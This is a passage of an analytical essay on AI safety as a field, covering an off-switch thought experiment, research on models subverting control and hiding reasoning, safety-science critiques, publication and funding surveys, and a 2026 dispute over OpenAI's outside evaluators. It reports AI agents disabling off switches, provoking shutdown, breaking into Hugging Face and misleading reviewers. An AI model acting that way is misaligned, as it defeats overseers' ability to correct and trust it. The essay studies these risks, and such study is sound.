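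The third candidate is that a system may resist correction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about an agent with an off switch. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for finishing its task and expects its overseer to switch it off half the time.

- If being switched off earns it 2 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 6 points on average and disabling it is worth 10, so the agent disables it.
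- If being switched off earns it 14 points, the agent does best by provoking the overseer into using the switch.
- If being switched off earns exactly 10 points, both motives disappear, but the agent now has a safety net. It will prefer a reckless method that earns 30 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. By provoking a shutdown whenever the method fails, it can average 12 points.

Engineers don't have this problem with ordinary machines, because an emergency brake doesn't resist being used. But the result applies to systems that maximise an expected score, and Grace objected that real systems do that only approximately. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real models resist correction. Apollo Research is now looking for such resistance inside OpenAI. It is studying whether training encourages models to subvert the methods used to control them, and whether anyone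 reading the models' reasoning would notice.

These questions about testing and correction meet the first requirement for a field, but the methods for answering them are less secure. One of the most useful methods is reading a model's written reasoning, which METR relied on to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But in October 2026, three former OpenAI researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the reasoning of the leading models is becoming harder to monitor.

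### A discipline of machine behaviour

Someone who accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 3 can still want a new discipline. Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, then both at MIT, argued for one in a 2018 essay, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*. They noted that the people who studied how AI systems behave were nearly always the people who built them, and thought this was as odd as leaving the study of human behaviour entirely to physiologists. Because reading a machine's code doesn't reveal how it will act among people and other machines, they wanted economists, psychologists and other social scientists to observe it from outside.

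A year later they developed the idea in *Nature* with 21 colleagues, borrowing four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen had asked about animals. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, a researcher could ask what in the network produces the flattery, which requires looking inside the model. The researcher could also ask, without looking inside, how training led to the flattery, what purpose it serves (such as keeping customers), and how it spread from one generation of products to the next.

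This case for a research field is easier to defend than the complexity argument because it doesn't depend on showing that unpredictable machines are dangerous. For the same reason, it gives funders little help in deciding what is urgent. Flattery in chatbots and attacks on hospitals are equally good subjects for a science of behaviour, and only an argument about harm can justify giving one priority.

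Observing machines from outside also requires knowing their surroundings. The apparent conflict between Wikipedia bots is an example of machine behaviour, and it looked much smaller once Geiger and Halfaker, who knew the site well, examined what each bot was for. Stuart Geiger later helped write the main objection to treating AI safety as something new.

### The objection from safety science

Kroll and colleagues think many writers on AI safety wrongly assume that AI is so alien that people must reinvent safety. Safety scientists have studied disasters across many industries for decades, and they treat safety as a property of the whole system, including managers, deadlines and maintenance as well as machines.

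They draw heavily on Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who showed that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The jolt of its legs unfolding probably made the software register a landing and switch off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software had each worked as designed.

Testing a component in one setting may also reveal little about how it will behave in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, a model's good benchmark score may reveal little about how the model will behave outside the benchmark.

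On this view, most AI safety research is misdirected because it makes models more reliable or better behaved, or produces audits and documents whose effect on safety nobody has measured. Roel Dobbe, a systems safety researcher at Delft University of Technology whom Kroll and colleagues cite, argues that many of these approaches equate better functionality with safety and pass responsibility down to front-line developers and users.

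The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by considering misuse in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. For example, a fraudster might ask a model to write a persuasive email to a company's staff. The text may be identical to a legitimate message, with the danger in a link or attachment that the fraudster adds later. The model has no access to either, so email filters and browsers are better placed to stop the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can misuse.

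Kroll and colleagues also deny that software is a special case. Large internet companies already keep complex, constantly changing services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering. If a team promises that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, it has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once it has used this up, it stops launching new features until the service is stable again. This works largely because senior managers agree to it beforehand, when no launch is at stake. But the rule also suits the company's own interests, because downtime costs it money. They accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

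### Why the objection is only half right

A safe component doesn't guarantee a safe system, but engineers still need to know what the component can do. Airlines, for example, depend on both good management and people who study how metal cracks.

Leveson's own method for finding hazards shows where AI safety research fits in. It is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Suppose a company lets an agent change its software, and an employee has to approve each change. The analysis has four steps:

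1. List the losses to avoid, such as a leak of customers' data.
2. Draw who controls what. Here the employee controls the agent, and the agent controls the software.
3. Look for control actions that would be unsafe, such as approving a change that exposes the data.
4. Work out how each could come about. The employee might be in a hurry, or the agent's description of the change might be misleading.

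Safety scientists know much less about when a model will mislead its reviewer than about how hurried employees behave, and a hazard analysis is incomplete without that knowledge. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a scenario from AI control, which is research on preventing harm from a model even if it is working against its developers. He identified several causes of possible losses and suggested that a more systematic analysis than developers now use would give better assurance.

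Narayanan and Kapoor's example is about a person misusing a model, but nobody was misusing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Filters and better password security might well have stopped those agents. But a company that protects its passwords still doesn't know whether its own agents would look for another way in, and it can find out only by studying them.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risks from hypothetical future inventions, especially when such questions draw attention away from real systems. This is hard to reconcile with safety science, which exists largely to foresee accidents that haven't happened. Long before the Three Mile Island accident, for example, researchers studied what happens when a reactor core loses its coolant. The objection is fairer when a hypothetical machine is described too vaguely for any experiment or analysis to bear on it.

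So the objection counts heavily against a field that studies models in isolation and ignores what other industries have learned. Surveys of AI safety papers can help to settle how far this describes the field.

### What the field publishes

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023. They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a familiar reliability problem, and only a few papers addressed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and should welcome people who doubt predictions of catastrophe. The range of work they found is broad partly because they searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". These terms cover work that many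 engineers would not think of as AI safety, such as making an image classifier more robust.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a narrower definition, limited to highly capable systems and to problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. In 2025 they outnumbered papers on AI ethics for the first time.

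| Kind of evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inner workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

These figures support the safety scientists, because a field that rarely examines systems in use will miss the kind of accident Leveson describes.

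The conferences also contain little of the research that would best justify AI safety as a separate field. Nearly three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave better. Only 28 were mainly about AI control, deception, dangerous abilities or biological risks, which include some of the questions that researchers in other fields don't study. More of this work exists than the count shows, because companies and institutes often publish it as reports or blog posts, and a paper on interpreting models may also help to detect deception.

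Silva and Oduro focus mainly on whose harm counts as a safety problem. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, against 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The definitions explain part of this, since they usually assigned social bias to ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an earlier study of the same divide, drew a similar line, counting a method for making a language model less harmful as safety and an analysis of gender bias in hiring software as ethics.

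One of Silva and Oduro's examples suggests that dividing work between AI safety and AI ethics can keep a problem from reaching people able to fix it. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety measures caused the harm, but the papers described it as an ethics problem, so a researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss it.

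### How people justified the field

The complexity argument played a fairly small part in the field's early history. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including many leading AI researchers. The letter argued that because AI was improving steadily and would have a growing effect on society, it was worth learning how to gain the benefits and avoid the pitfalls. It summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An accompanying document listed research on verification, security and human control, as well as law and economics.

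*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made the case for the field by describing problems it could work on. Many of its examples involved an imagined cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt. It might need more human feedback than people have time to give, experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor. The paper said that extreme scenarios were not needed to justify studying these problems. Dobbe and the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji later compared the paper with real accidents. They found its vocabulary useful but too narrow, because it left out much of what happens around a system once people are using it.

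Governments came closer to the complexity argument. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute said its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, which concerns the unpredictability of progress more than that of any one machine. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

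*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history based on 323 recorded events up to June 2026, traces the field's move from philosophy to experiment. The share of events classed as foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. The first figure comes from only nine events, but the field's papers clearly show the same shift.

The same history is good evidence that outsiders use the field's results. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, and the number of papers about it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then most AI developers regarded the method as ordinary practice. Governments can also use AISI's break-in tests without accepting a particular theory of superintelligence.

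### People and money

By one rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Such counts depend on what qualifies as AI safety work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad definition includes more papers than a thousand people could write.

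The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what the main non-government funders give. These are the five that expect to give most in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
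| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders, the total is roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses. The Longview forecast, for example, was made by doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about $520 for every dollar on the funders' list. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the list leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety, and the investment figure includes buildings and chips that safety researchers also use.

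*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. It relies on individually listed grants, which total $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient Giving alone probably gave more than that in 2025, so philanthropists very likely still provide most of the outside money.

A field that depends on so few donors is vulnerable to their mistakes and preferences. Some of the money also ties the field to the companies it studies. In 2017, a single $30 million grant to OpenAI made up most of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, now expects to be one of the field's three biggest funders.

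### The dispute over independence

Access may matter even more than money, because only the companies can show outsiders how they train and test their strongest models. Kroll and colleagues warn that appointing an official critic achieves little unless the critic has independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. Events at OpenAI in late 2026 tested most of these conditions.

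METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack had shown what outsiders could find out in that time. But on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing reports that the company might have limited the audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

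Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published details of the alleged violations.

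The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only in conversation, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and he responds that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

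Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to do so for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to end her access, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

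Outsiders can't tell which account is right while OpenAI withholds the evidence. The three cases may not have the same explanation, since the reason Wang reports doesn't involve outside evaluators. But whatever the true reason, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. If staff don't know which conversations are allowed, cautious staff may say less. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

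The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that will examine the company's work from inside. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

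Their access is narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo also obtained the right to tell the public about the limits on its work, so readers of its reports can judge what it might have missed.

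Reactor safety researchers once had a similar problem, because until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, pressed for more attention to reactor safety and lost his post in 1973. Congress then split the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency with legal powers to inspect plants. OpenAI's assessors have no such powers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for admitting them voluntarily, but because their access is voluntary, OpenAI can decide how much they see.
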